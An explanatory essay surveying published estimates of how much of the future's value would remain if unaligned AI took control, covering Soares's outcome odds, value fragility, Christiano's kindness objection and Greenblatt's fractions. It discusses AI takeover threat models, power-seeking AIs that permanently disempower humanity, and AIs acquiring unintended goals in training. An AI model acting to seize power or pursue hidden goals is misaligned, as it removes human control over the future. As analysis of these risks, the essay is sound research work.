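# How valuable would a future controlled by unaligned AI be? The published estimates

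## What is being compared and what a fraction of value means

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what people want of them. An AI is unaligned, or misaligned, when its goals are not those its makers intended. Researchers worry that a capable enough unaligned AI, or a group of them, could gain lasting control over humanity and its resources against human wishes, an outcome they call AI takeover. Most of the literature deals with how likely a takeover is and how to prevent one. A smaller part deals with how much the future would be worth afterwards, which depends on what the AIs do with the world. Alignment researchers and philosophers have variously answered that such a future would be worthless, have real value, or be worse than an empty universe, and they have sometimes given numbers. Most of the numbers are quick guesses in forum posts and comments, and the people who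 wrote them usually say so.

The comparison is between two futures. In the aligned future, advanced AI does what humans want, so humans, or successors they choose, decide how resources are used. In the other, an unaligned AI decides. Even in the aligned future, humans with perfectly obedient AI could decide badly, and how badly is a large part of the dispute.

Almost all the resources at stake lie beyond Earth. These cosmic resources are the matter and energy of all the galaxies that a civilization from Earth could reach. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider the settlement of other star systems feasible and even likely if humanity survives. They add that it could begin within years or decades if AI drives an explosive industrial expansion, and that early settlement would capture essentially all the resources that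 will ever be available to us. They think a civilization flourishing across one galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as one that never left our solar system. If a galaxy is worth even one billion solar systems, using it one percentage point better is worth ten million solar systems.

The welfare of the roughly eight billion people now alive is tiny compared with totals like these, and most of the estimates leave it out. Some authors consider it separately. The forum post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* treats the deaths of everyone alive at the time as the main reason, though not the only one, why extinction by AI would be bad, and it assesses those deaths from a different moral perspective than total welfare across the cosmos. A high estimate of the AI future's value is therefore no reassurance about people who already exist, which matters to readers who give those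 people special weight.

### The retained fraction

An estimate of this kind gives the share of the aligned future's value that would remain if an unaligned AI took control. As a formula:

retained fraction = (value of the AI future − value of the zero point) ÷ (value of the aligned future − value of the zero point)

The zero point is the outcome assigned a value of zero, usually a universe that nobody ever uses. A fraction of 1 means that the AI future is as good as the aligned one, and a fraction of 0 means that it is only as good as the zero point. A negative fraction means that it would be better if nobody used the universe. Some authors sort futures into bins, from utopia to dystopia, and each bin corresponds only to a range of fractions.

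There is no unit for the value of a galaxy, so Moorhouse and MacAskill compare futures using gambles. By their definition, a near-best future is more than twice as good as a lesser future if and only if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the lesser one. The retained fraction can be defined in the same way. Suppose that getting the AI future for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that yields the aligned future with probability p and the zero outcome otherwise. Then the value of the AI future equals p times the value of the aligned future plus (1 − p) times the value of the zero outcome, and solving for p gives the formula above. An AI future that retains a quarter of the value is therefore as good as a 25% chance of the aligned future and a 75% chance of the zero outcome.

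This works only for moral views that meet the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a basic result of decision theory, as MacAskill (2025) explains in *Better Futures*, the collection that includes the essay. The view must rank any two prospects, and its rankings must not go in circles. For any outcome between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two must be equally good. Adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others must not change which of them ranks higher. A view on which some futures are incomparable breaks these conditions without being obviously unreasonable, and it yields no fraction. Rating a gamble highly also doesn't make it permissible to take, since one can hope for the risky prospect and still think it wrong to run large risks on other people's behalf.

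An example with invented numbers shows how much hangs on the zero point. Let the aligned future score 1,000 and the AI future 250.

| Zero point | Its score | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|
| A universe nobody ever uses | 0 | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 0.25 |
| A universe that aliens settle, to modest effect | 200 | 50 ÷ 800 ≈ 0.06 |
| A universe that aliens settle rather well | 400 | −150 ÷ 600 = −0.25 |
| A universe full of suffering | −1,000 | 1,250 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 0.63 |

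Each future is the same in every row, but the fraction ranges from −0.25 to 0.63. The alien rows matter because some authors hold it against an unaligned AI that it would displace other civilizations. The negative figure can also be read as a statement about a gamble, in which getting the zero outcome for certain is as good as a one-in-five chance of the aligned future and a four-in-five chance of the AI future (0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 250 = 400).

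The fraction helps us work out how much value preventing a takeover would add. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, treats both human extinction and misaligned takeover as futures of roughly zero value. In his illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding such outcomes this century, and the future it then gets is 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing the whole 20% risk therefore gains 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. In this calculation, the retained fraction is about zero. If all of the risk were takeover, and the AI future kept half the value of the human one, the gain would be 1%.

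### Four choices behind each number

Two people can both write "about 10%" and mean quite different things, because each has settled four matters, often without saying so.

An estimate depends partly on whose values are used to judge the future. An author may use present convictions, a particular moral theory, or idealized values, meaning what a person or group would want after learning more and reflecting well. MacAskill treats part of this difference as a matter of vocabulary. A moral realist, who believes in objective facts about value, speaks of the correct moral view, while an antirealist can speak of the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection. The author must still choose whose reflection counts. If the standard is the author's own idealized values, a future controlled by other humans already falls somewhat short, and some of the published fractions include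 an explicit discount for this. If the standard is humanity's idealized values, the human-controlled future in the denominator is no longer discounted, so the AI's fraction is lower, other things equal.

The aligned future may also mean either the best one possible or the one that humans would really produce. Moorhouse and MacAskill measure against a "best feasible future", which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. An AI future worth 5% of that would be worth half as much as the human future in MacAskill's illustration, which is itself worth 10%. The philosopher Toby Ord, who defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, deliberately left open whether potential means the value of the best future still available to us or the expected value if we followed the best possible policy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI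 an Existential Risk?*, finds problems with both definitions. Under the first, very good futures remain "open" even to a totalitarian regime or an AI in charge, in the sense that it could choose them if it wanted. Under the second, merely learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could qualify as a catastrophe.

The phrase "unaligned AI" is also used in different ways. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* uses it for any system that does not share human preferences, of the sort people might build by default if technical alignment makes too little progress. Carlsmith considers a narrower class of systems, those whose faulty objectives lead them to seek power in unintended ways, up to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. The difference matters because an AI's seizure of power is evidence about its values. For example, in a group of 100 imperfectly aligned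 AIs (the numbers are again invented), 80 might have some concern for others and retain half the value if they were in control, while 20 have none and would retain nothing. The average is 0.40. If 5% of the first group and 60% of the second seize power when they can, four considerate AIs and twelve indifferent ones end up in control, and the average among them is 0.125. The selection could instead favor considerate AIs if they had their own reasons to take over, but an estimate for all 100 AIs would still measure something different from an estimate for only those that seize power.

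Finally, an estimate may describe either a typical future or an average over many possible futures. If ninety AI futures in a hundred are worth nothing, nine retain 0.8 and one is worth −3, the typical future is worth zero and the average is 0.042. If the one bad future is worth −10 instead, the average drops to −0.028, but the typical future is still worth zero. Typical and average values can also differ among futures in which humanity survives. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns that even if only a narrow range of futures captures most achievable value, it doesn't follow that the expected value of the future is barely above zero. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, for example, but aircraft are common because people set out to build them.

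The average of several possible fractions can differ greatly from the ratio of the average values. Suppose there is an even chance that the aligned and AI futures are worth 1,000 and 100, respectively, or 10 each. The two fractions, 0.1 and 1, average to 0.55, but the ratio of the average values is 55 ÷ 505, or about 0.11. Anyone using the fraction to weigh gambles needs the second figure, because the first gives both cases equal weight even though far more is at stake in one. Authors who give a single number rarely say which they mean.

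### Human survival is a separate question

An AI could leave humans a comfortable Earth and turn the rest of the reachable universe into something worthless. Everyone would live, but the fraction of value retained would be close to zero. An AI could also kill everyone and fill the galaxies with minds whose lives are good, in which case the fraction might be high. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* contrasts extinction caused by AI with extinction caused by an asteroid. The asteroid would leave a universe without complex life, whereas the AIs would probably build a cosmic civilization of their own. The argument that extinction loses the whole future therefore applies to AI only with a further premise about what that civilization is worth.

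MacAskill uses "surviving" to mean avoiding a near-total loss of value, so a humanity that lived on under an AI that wasted everything would not have survived in his sense. He also allows that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if those systems converged on the right moral view and acted on it. Carlsmith thinks permanent human disempowerment would probably be an existential catastrophe, but he grants that the loss would be much smaller for anyone optimistic about what the AIs would do. He suggests several possible reasons for optimism, including that the AIs might be conscious, feel pleasure, or be partly aligned. He also cares about how the handover happens. He writes that sharing power with AI may turn out to be the right path, but that humanity should choose it on purpose and with full knowledge. A fraction that compares only outcomes does not account for that concern.

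### Ethical views and acausal trade

Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of welfare, whoever has it. Vast numbers of beings therefore matter, including AIs if they have welfare. Hedonists think welfare consists of good and bad conscious experiences, while preference utilitarians think it consists of getting what one wants. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* gives the example of a civilization of conscious paperclip makers who take satisfaction in each new paperclip. Both kinds of utilitarian would find value there. If the paperclip makers weren't conscious, a hedonist would find none, but a preference utilitarian might find as much as before. It doesn't matter in itself on either version that the AIs' goals are not human ones. People who hold an objective-list view, on which knowledge, friendship and beauty also make a life go well, could think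 that a galaxy of blissful minds without these goods lacks almost everything of value.

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give preventing suffering moderately or overwhelmingly more weight than creating happiness. In draft work that allows for uncertainty between moral theories, MacAskill ends up counting bads such as suffering about 4 to 10 times as heavily as goods such as happiness. A future with 100 units of happiness and 15 of suffering scores 85 if the two count equally, 40 if suffering counts four times, and −50 if it counts ten times. On some suffering-focused views, the only good outcome may be to leave most of the accessible cosmos untouched. The retained fraction then no longer measures how much value is kept, because the aligned future can score below zero. If it scores −100 and the AI future −50, the fraction is 0.5, which looks like a loss of half the value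 although the AI future is better.

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on its reasoning about what the other would do. Suppose two civilizations are too far apart to exchange signals, but each cares about what happens in the other's region. Each can work out that the other probably exists and faces the same decision. If each concludes that its own choice to help goes together with a similar choice by the other, each may spend some resources on what the other values, and both gain. Whether this reasoning is sound depends on unsettled questions in decision theory, and Moorhouse and MacAskill list never engaging in such trade, or engaging in it wrongly, among the ways a future could lose much of its value. Acausal trade matters for the estimates because an AI whose own goals are worthless might still spend, say, 5% of its resources on things we value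 in the hope of a return elsewhere, which would put the retained fraction near 0.05. Distant agents could also make threats by the same reasoning, and an AI that carried one out, or provoked one, could lower the fraction.

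## Estimates near zero

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), expects an unaligned AI to waste almost all of the future's potential value. He set out this view in a 2022 essay, *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, which his colleague Rob Bensinger assembled and expanded from an earlier draft and conversations between them. Soares thinks that machines can be people, hopes that humans will build conscious minds in silicon with joys of their own, and expects the best possible future to look unrecognizably alien. But he doesn't expect AI built by anything like current methods to produce such a future.

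### Seven outcomes and their odds

Bensinger asked Soares to sort outcomes into seven categories and say how likely each was in four scenarios. In the best scenario, people solve every problem in aiming a superintelligence at what we would ideally want. In the second, humans never build advanced AI or radically increase their own intelligence. Soares finds this so implausible that he supposes we live in a simulation whose operator keeps stopping us. In the third, a randomly chosen alien species that has aligned its own superintelligence arrives tomorrow and takes over. In the fourth, humans build and deploy a superintelligence that isn't aligned with what we would ideally want.

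Soares's estimates concern what he calls our universe-shard, the part of the universe we could reach before meeting the cosmic horizon or the defended border of an alien civilization. He gives an empty shard a value of zero. The table lists his odds, so a 1 next to a 9 means one chance in ten. He uses "~0" for any probability above zero but below 0.5%.

| Outcome | Definition | Unassisted humans, left alone | Unassisted humans, allowing for aliens | Misaligned AI |
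|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the potential value | 10 | 1 | ~0 |
| Weak Utopia | Below 95%, but at least as good as filling the shard with glorious, merely human civilizations | 50 | 5 | ~0 |
| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like a fairly happy person's in 2022 | 2 | 7 | ~0 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than that, but no worse than an empty shard, with much conscious experience | 5 | 5 | 1 |
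| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty shard | 1 | 1 | ~0 |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 |

Unassisted humans have two columns because Soares thinks that without superintelligence we would probably be overrun. He gives a 20% chance that humans keep the shard, 50% that evolved aliens take it and 30% that a misaligned AI built by aliens does. The fourth column weights the outcomes by these chances. If the alien-built AI has the same odds as a misaligned AI built by humans, his odds for aliens alone work out to roughly 40% for Pretty Good, 50% for the two Meh categories together, 5% for Weak Dystopia and only a few percent for either utopia. Aligned superintelligence is his benchmark for how well things can go.

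He calls the probabilities "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff" and gives them only because they are more informative than words like "unlikely". He ranks the four scenarios, from best to worst, as aligned superintelligence, unassisted humans, random aliens and misaligned AI. His "vague intuition" is that value drops by a big factor at each step, even excluding aliens who are sadists or who fill space with worthless patterns. If that factor were ten (an invented figure), the misaligned AI scenario would have a thousandth of the value of the aligned superintelligence scenario.

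The odds and the ranking are not fully consistent. Unassisted humans who are left alone have 10 chances in 73 of a Strong Utopia, which alone makes their average at least 13% of the potential value. That is less than a tenfold loss, yet Soares writes of a future "orders of magnitude" worse for a humanity that gives up superintelligence. He may mean a typical future rather than the average, or he may be allowing for the aliens. He warns that some of his numbers would turn out to be inconsistent if he thought about them longer.

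### What the misaligned row implies

Soares clearly puts the value of a typical future under misaligned AI at or very close to zero. The average is less clear because of the rounding. He doesn't publish a figure for the fraction of value retained, so the arithmetic below is not his.

A Strong Utopia is worth at most 100% of the potential value, so a chance just under 0.5% would add just under half a percentage point to the average. A Weak Utopia is worth less than 95%, so the same chance would add a little less. A Pretty Good future adds almost nothing if ordinary happy lives fall as far short of the potential as Soares believes. The good outcomes he rounded off could therefore add about one percentage point in total.

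The outcomes he considers likely could be worth less than that. Suppose, again with an invented number, that a shard full of fairly happy 2022 lives has 1% of the potential value. Conscious Meh is then worth between zero and 1%, and a one-in-ten chance of it adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the average. Unconscious Meh has the same upper limit, but Soares's standard example of it is a universe filled with tiny molecular squiggles, which he considers worthless. Most of the average value of the AI future could therefore come from good outcomes whose probabilities his table rounds to "~0". If he meant something like 0.01% for each of them, they would add only about 0.02 points, and the average would be close to zero. The two dystopias, whose probabilities are also rounded to "~0", would lower the average.

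Whether the answer is zero or 1% makes little difference to how hard to work on preventing a takeover, since prevention saves at least 99% of the value either way. The benchmark matters more. Soares compares the AI's future with one that gets us what we would ideally want. Someone who expected human-directed futures to achieve only a tenth of that potential, as in MacAskill's illustration, would conclude that an AI future worth up to 1% of the ideal retains up to 10% of the value.

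His estimate also covers a very broad class of AIs. A reply in the discussion under the essay defined a misaligned AI as any that takes permanent control and does anything other than exactly what we wanted, even if the difference is small. An AI that did what we wanted without anyone trying to make it do so would count as aligned by default. Soares must therefore think either that AIs that do almost what we wanted are very rare or that they also lose nearly all of the future's value.

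### Why he puts AI below aliens

Soares expects worse from our own AI than from a species we have never met, mainly because of how the AI's goals come about and his view of consciousness.

Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but we ended up with many separate desires that had once helped them reproduce. Soares calls these desires the "shatterings" of the original target. Aliens would have different shatterings, but of a similar target, so he expects some overlap with ours. They would probably also have had to fit the design of their brains into a small genome, and have lived in societies at some stage. AI developers select for whatever makes a system capable as soon as possible, and he expects the shatterings of that target to have much less in common with what we value. He thinks breeding AIs in a pen and rewarding them for proliferating wouldn't solve the problem,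 because the machines and the pen would still differ from biology in too many ways.

He says that his guess about aliens being better than AI "can just be wrong, easily", since we have a sample of only one evolved intelligent species. An alien who shares some of our concerns is more likely to do both very good and very bad things, though he guesses that the good prevails.

The paperclip maximizer, the best-known example of a misaligned AI, shows why Soares expects a future controlled by one to be dull as well as alien. In the version he quotes, a laboratory tries to train a research system, perhaps to obey orders safely, and patches each failure it notices, but the system still ends up with a goal the laboratory missed. That goal might derive from something like a counter of reward signals. If a small physical pattern satisfies it, and more copies satisfy it more, the AI's best use of a galaxy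 is to find the pattern that satisfies the goal most per unit of matter and repeat it everywhere. The pattern might look like a paperclip, though nobody asked for paperclips. Soares says the story is far too specific to be a forecast, and he uses it to show how little such a process resembles evolution. The conclusion that the universe would become uniform depends on the AI wanting ever more of something compact. Soares concedes that some aliens might have goals that simple too, and he isn't sure how much luck was involved in humans turning out otherwise.

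Soares starts from the idea that consciousness may be an accident of our evolutionary history, not something every capable mind must have. He imagines a time machine that repeatedly performs a random series of actions and resets time until a specified outcome occurs. If that outcome were a universe full of paperclips, the machine would end up producing factories, spacecraft and good defenses for both, without any thought having occurred. Steering the world toward a complicated result therefore doesn't by itself require experience. The example doesn't show whether the AI systems people actually build would have experiences, since those systems must get results by learning and planning and can't retry without limit.

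He also warns about inferring inner life from behavior. Suppose moral worth depended on silently remarking "I sneezed" to oneself after sneezing. Dogs sneeze for the same ancestral reasons as we do, but that doesn't show whether they make the remark, which has a separate explanation. He suspects that many people infer similar experience directly from similar behavior, partly because we tend to see minds even in stick figures. His own account of consciousness includes at least one rather foolish mental shortcut, which he thinks is plausibly rare among aliens and very likely rare among misaligned AIs. He doesn't spell out the account and offers these examples only to show that his view isn't crazy.

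He is about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of hundreds of random, unrelated superintelligences would be conscious. In a footnote, he says he thinks that probably almost none would be, but there is some chance he is wrong about minds in general, in which case many might be. He says the figure is possibly too extreme.

How much the consciousness argument matters depends on the moral view. For a hedonist, it would be enough to put the retained fraction near zero. Soares relies on it less. He guesses that the most common kind of alien has no experiences but still does something interesting with its galaxies, and he finds it plausible that humanity would, on reflection, strongly prefer such neighbors to empty space. He also gives misaligned AI a one-in-ten chance of producing a future with plenty of consciousness, but still puts that future in his "Meh" category. He says that if consciousness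 turned out to be very common, he could see more worlds in which misaligned AI produces good outcomes.

### The fragility of value

Soares's argument derives from one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that has reliably inherited human morals in detail, along with the standards by which we revise them. On this view, a future shaped by goals even slightly different from ours loses most of its value.

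The claim rests partly on the idea that human values are complex. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article on a website that explains AI alignment, begins with the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things people consider good in themselves. It argues that the list is as complicated as it looks, that nobody could encode it in a page of computer code, and that it has no simple core from which an AI could derive the rest. The article concedes that one can't establish this for certain without first settling what makes values correct, and the support it offers is mostly an intuition about the length of the list.

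Complexity alone wouldn't make value fragile, since an AI might get most of a long list of human values right and keep most of the value. Yudkowsky also claims that some items are indispensable. His *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) names sympathy, boredom and consciousness, and says that losing any one of them would lose most of the expected value of the future. But if aliens had evolved only these few, he writes, we might want to be friends with them. He calls making such a shortlist a fool's errand because human nature is so complicated.

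Boredom is the least obvious of the three. An agent without boredom that had found the best experience, or the best pattern of matter, would have no reason to do anything except repeat it. Some readers objected that any efficient mind must have something like boredom, because it has to keep exploring. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, one commenter made this argument for optimizers that have not searched most of their space, and another asked whether such optimizers would also feel hunger whenever they needed to eat. Exploring as a means differs from enjoying variety for its own sake, because a mind that explores only to find the best option can stop when it has found it.

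In the 2011 paper, Yudkowsky argues more generally that most randomly chosen goals lead to sterile futures, because the agents that hold them don't share our sense that novelty and diversity matter. An early critic replied that nobody has to choose goals at random. The critic thought that goals are far less often repugnant to us when they arise among many agents evolving alongside one another, so we should study the conditions that gave rise to curiosity and affection and keep the future within them. The critic also thought Yudkowsky's picture applied fully only if a single AI's abilities grew so quickly that nothing was left to compete with it. Soares partly agrees with the critic, since he also expects evolved minds to do better than random ones, but he denies that AI training belongs in the same category as evolution. The near-zero estimates require pessimistic answers to two separate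 questions, which are where the goals come from and how fast value falls as they drift from ours.

### The charge of human chauvinism

*Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a 2023 post by Soares, answers an objection often put to him and Yudkowsky, that insisting on human values over those of a successor species looks like prejudice. Soares distinguishes his selfish wishes, such as his liking for vanilla ice cream, from broader ones, such as wanting everyone to have ice cream they enjoy and alien minds to find alien satisfactions. He wants AI to share the broader wishes, and he would count a future full of weird artificial minds having their own kind of fun as a win.

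Soares concludes that caring about all kinds of minds is itself a human value, and that an AI will have it only if something puts it there. In his example, we would gladly see an ant-queen's desires fulfilled, but she may not care about ours. Someone who welcomes diversity therefore has as much reason as anyone to worry about what AIs will want.

In the 2022 essay, he adds that this openness can't mean giving equal weight to every possible goal. Someone who did that would have no preferences left, and would be indifferent between a galaxy of friendly, conscious aliens and a galaxy of paperclips. It doesn't mean averaging our compassion with other people's lack of it either. If the ant-people were about to wipe out a gentler species, he would bargain on the victims' behalf, and wouldn't care less about them to please the ants. He also doubts that fairness outweighs everything else. If our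 region of space were three times as rich as an alien neighbor's, he thinks we probably shouldn't hand over a third of it to make the shares equal, because most of the value would be lost in the transfer. He would still be glad to have the neighbors, even if that left us with a smaller region.

This is a good answer to the accusation of prejudice against silicon, but it doesn't settle how likely an AI is to share the broad wishes. One commenter under the post agreed that an AI probably wouldn't acquire them by default, but thought they might be anywhere from easy to hard to instil. Soares replied that he wasn't trying to imply the stronger claim, that they would be hard to instil. An estimate near zero needs that claim, however, and several people in the thread doubted it. One suggested that evolution made humans considerate because they lived among others whose help they needed, so training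 AIs together in settings that reward cooperation might do the same. Another imagined an AI made up of many specialists that compete and cooperate under a kind of constitution and come to value that arrangement for its own sake.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected most strongly, on the narrower question of whether an AI would have any concern for weak creatures who happen to exist. He called this concern "kindness" and estimated that humans collectively devote well over a millionth of their resources to it. He believed Soares and Yudkowsky were about 90% sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. Yudkowsky argued, as Christiano understood him, that human kindness depended on many accidents, including our need to trade favors and our use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from this list. If ten unrelated accidents each made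 us a little kinder, other minds would have accidents of their own, and the effects would tend to average out. AI developers also train their systems to imitate people and to appear kind, which he thought at least as promising a source of kindness as anything in our evolutionary past. He wrote that "~0% seems like a joke", though he could see the probability of kindness falling to 50% or somewhat lower.

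Christiano did find one argument on the other side compelling. Evolution shaped humans before they were smart enough to work out when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes smart. If kindness hurts the AI's performance in training, enough training will remove it. He doubted that kindness would hurt performance.

Soares didn't accept that humans are kind in the required sense. He said that if we had the chance to help a weak species, we would want to teach it friendship and help it grow up, and wouldn't simply grant its wishes. He argued that there are many ways to "care" about the "preferences" of "weak agents", and that an AI is likely to end up with one that leaves us dead or unrecognizable. He wasn't sure he would put his confidence in this above 90%. Christiano replied that most people who wanted to help would consult the beneficiaries, learn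 that they didn't want to be killed, and so not kill them.

Little of this directly changes the retained fraction, since a millionth of the AI's resources would keep only about 0.0001% of the value of the cosmos, however well the people alive fared. But the same reasoning applies to the larger question of how valuable the AI's future would be. If a trained mind picks up many loosely related wants, as Christiano expects, it is more likely that some of them are worth satisfying on a large scale. Christiano also thought the thread argued against the wrong view. He summarized the view of the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Rich Sutton, two prominent defenders of AI successors, as accepting that AIs will want different things from us, while denying that we should make enormous sacrifices, or keep AIs as slaves forever, to make sure that human wishes win. They would point out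 that our ancestors also lost control over values, and that we are glad they did. On this account, the thread persuades mainly by assuming a sterile universe, which is unrealistic.

Carlsmith raises a different worry in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024). He agrees that we can't count every preference as equally worth satisfying, because that would give too much to paperclip maximizers and sadists. But he thinks the AI safety discussion sometimes goes on to treat the preferences of others as having no weight of their own, and that this doesn't follow. Someone persuaded by him might put the value of a universe of squiggles slightly above zero, if the squiggle-maker has preferences of a kind that matter.

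*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book for a general audience, argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Its reasoning about goals is the same as in the earlier writings. It holds that AIs don't end up with the goals developers train for, just as evolution selected for eating energy-rich food and produced a species that invents sweeteners without calories. The title's claim is about survival. Christiano had asked them to be less confident about that, and he could be right without their estimate of the future's value changing.

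## Estimates of a sizeable fraction

In a 2024 post on the discussion site LessWrong (*Eric Neyman's Shortform*), Eric Neyman wrote that people who work on AI alignment, himself included, had generally not thought enough about whether a world with aligned AI would be better, by their own values, than a world with unaligned AI.

Neyman broke the question into parts. He asked whether a misaligned AI creates a world that "rounds to zero" or one that still has substantial positive value. He also asked how far the case for aligned AI depends on humans using it to work out what they should do with it, and on the people in control having idealized values like one's own. Other parts concerned AI welfare and how much value is lost if the world pursues the right values ineffectively, or pursues values only slightly correlated with them. Readers mostly disagreed with the post at first. Its agreement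 score was around −15 when Neyman asked whether they objected to his claim about the field, the questions or the tone.

Most of the answers had no numbers. One person expected an unaligned AI to fill the universe with some pattern that exploits a flaw in its goals, leaving few minds of any kind, but thought that an AI that ignored humans and wanted to create happy minds would be only "slightly disappointing". Another had decided that human chauvinism approximately works, because any test for a good successor is very brittle, and hadn't found a way past the fragility of value. A third expected plenty of value in worlds that nobody had optimized for that person's values, but thought it meaningless to combine joy and suffering into a single number.

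One answer that did include fractions is apparently by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, where he works on technical AI safety (Dwarkesh Patel, *Ryan Greenblatt*, 2026). Comments that Greenblatt posted under his own name on the Effective Altruism Forum make closely matching arguments and supply much of the reasoning behind the numbers. He wrote some of them in reply to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He called the comments quick and somewhat messy, and warned that he might be biased because he works on preventing AI takeover. He had considered writing up his overall view but didn't think it was urgent, though he found the lack of such a write-up embarrassing for the field.

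### From the numbers to a fraction

In his answer to Neyman, Greenblatt measures value relative to a future he controls himself. He guesses that many other humans, especially those who care about using vast amounts of computation, would on reflection have values pretty similar to his. Control by humans in general therefore "only loses like 1⁄3 of the value". He would probably like an AI's values less, so AI control is "more like 1⁄9 of the value". Both figures leave out trade, and he calls them "incredibly unconfident".

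If humans keep two thirds and the AI keeps one ninth, the retained fraction is (1/9) ÷ (2/3) = 1/6, or about 0.17. Greenblatt doesn't do this division himself, but the result fits his remark on the Effective Altruism Forum that a misaligned takeover probably eliminates a high fraction of the future's value.

His wording could also mean that human control leaves about a third of the value. A third and a ninth form a natural series, in which each step away from his own control loses two thirds of the remaining value. The ratio would then be 1/3. The word "only" favors the first reading, because it would be an odd way to describe losing two thirds.

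Acausal trade raises the fraction on either reading. Later in the thread, Greenblatt guesses, with a question mark, that the gains from it might be 10% of the value of our universe. If both futures gain that much, the AI's future is worth 0.11 + 0.10 = 0.21 and the human one 0.67 + 0.10 = 0.77, so the ratio is a little over a quarter. He also says that perhaps half of the value of misaligned AI control comes from acausal trade and half from the AI itself being valuable. This agrees well with the other figures, which are 10% for trade and a ninth, or about 11%, for the AI itself.

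The next table shows how the fraction changes with the amount of trade and with who benefits from it. The calculations are not Greenblatt's. The table gives gains as shares of the value of a future under Greenblatt's own control.

| Gains from trade | If humans keep 2/3 | If humans keep 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 10% in both futures | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 10% under humans only | 0.14 | 0.26 |
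| 10% under AI only | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 100% in both futures | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The last row matters because Greenblatt thinks it reasonably likely that most of the value at stake comes from acausal trade. If it does, and an AI trades as well as humans would, the difference between AI and human goals affects only a small part of the total value, and the fraction approaches 1. If the AI trades badly or does harm elsewhere, a large role for trade lowers the fraction, possibly below zero, as one person in the thread argued.

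The result also depends on Greenblatt judging futures by his own values. If he instead used humanity's idealized values, expected humans to act on them, and still rated the AI's future at a ninth, the fraction before trade would be 0.11.

Greenblatt says that misaligned AI control is considerably better than nobody ever making heavy use of intergalactic resources, but probably somewhat worse than there being no spacefaring civilization from Earth. Both can be true because aliens might use the resources if we didn't. His estimate can therefore look optimistic or pessimistic depending on the baseline. Suppose that the chance of aliens makes the absence of an Earth civilization worth 0.25 on his scale, a figure invented for illustration. With the first reading and 10% from trade, the AI's future scores 0.21 and the human one 0.77. The retained fraction is 0.28 measured from an unused universe,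 and −0.04 ÷ 0.52, or about −0.08, measured from a universe without us.

The ranking also implies that he expects aliens to do better than a misaligned AI. If there were an even chance that aliens would otherwise take our resources, the aliens' use of those resources would have to be worth more than 0.42 on his scale for the AI to rank lower. Soares also ranks aliens above AI, though he thinks both would waste far more. But in the forum comments, Greenblatt suspects that people are too pessimistic about AIs as moral agents in a way they aren't about aliens.

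### Why humans would keep most of the value

In his forum comments, Greenblatt argues that the vast majority of moral value, under humans or AIs, will come from someone deliberately trying to create it, rather than as a side effect of ordinary economic life. He expects only a tiny fraction of available computation to go toward economic production, and only a smaller fraction of that to matter morally. Even that computation would matter much less than the same amount spent on creating good lives. The value of the human future therefore depends on how many resources go to people who are trying to do good and on what those people consider good.

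In his answer to Neyman, he expects a high fraction of intergalactic computation, perhaps more than half, to go to uses that people choose after careful reflection and with an altruistic bent. He thinks it is relatively natural for humans to reflect and grow smarter, and that people who don't reflect probably won't care about spending vast amounts of intergalactic resources. The very rich already spend a reasonable share of their money on altruism, and the rest often goes to positional goods, which people want because others can't have them and which are unlikely to use up galaxies.

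Greenblatt gives an example of how a minority could end up with most of the computation. People with 10% of all resources reflect on their moral views and want to help as many beings as possible, while those with the other 90% compete for status. The status seekers might bid up land on Earth to very high prices, or buy the coolest-looking stars. None of this requires much computation, so the altruists can buy computation cheaply. He admits that computation might become a status good too, but he finds that unlikely unless people reflect heavily, in which case he would also expect more altruism.

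The example depends on a market in which the altruists are free to buy. If a small group controlled the AI and preferred to keep distant galaxies idle, nobody could make them sell. The example also assumes that the altruists hold a real share of resources. Greenblatt's evidence is that the richest people devote large fractions of their wealth to what they claim is altruism, and that people who say they are interested in reflection and large-scale altruism already have some economic weight, especially among groups with influence over AI. He isn't totally certain of this. Today's philanthropy is weak evidence about how people would use galaxies, since no donor has had to choose between using a galaxy for others and leaving it alone.

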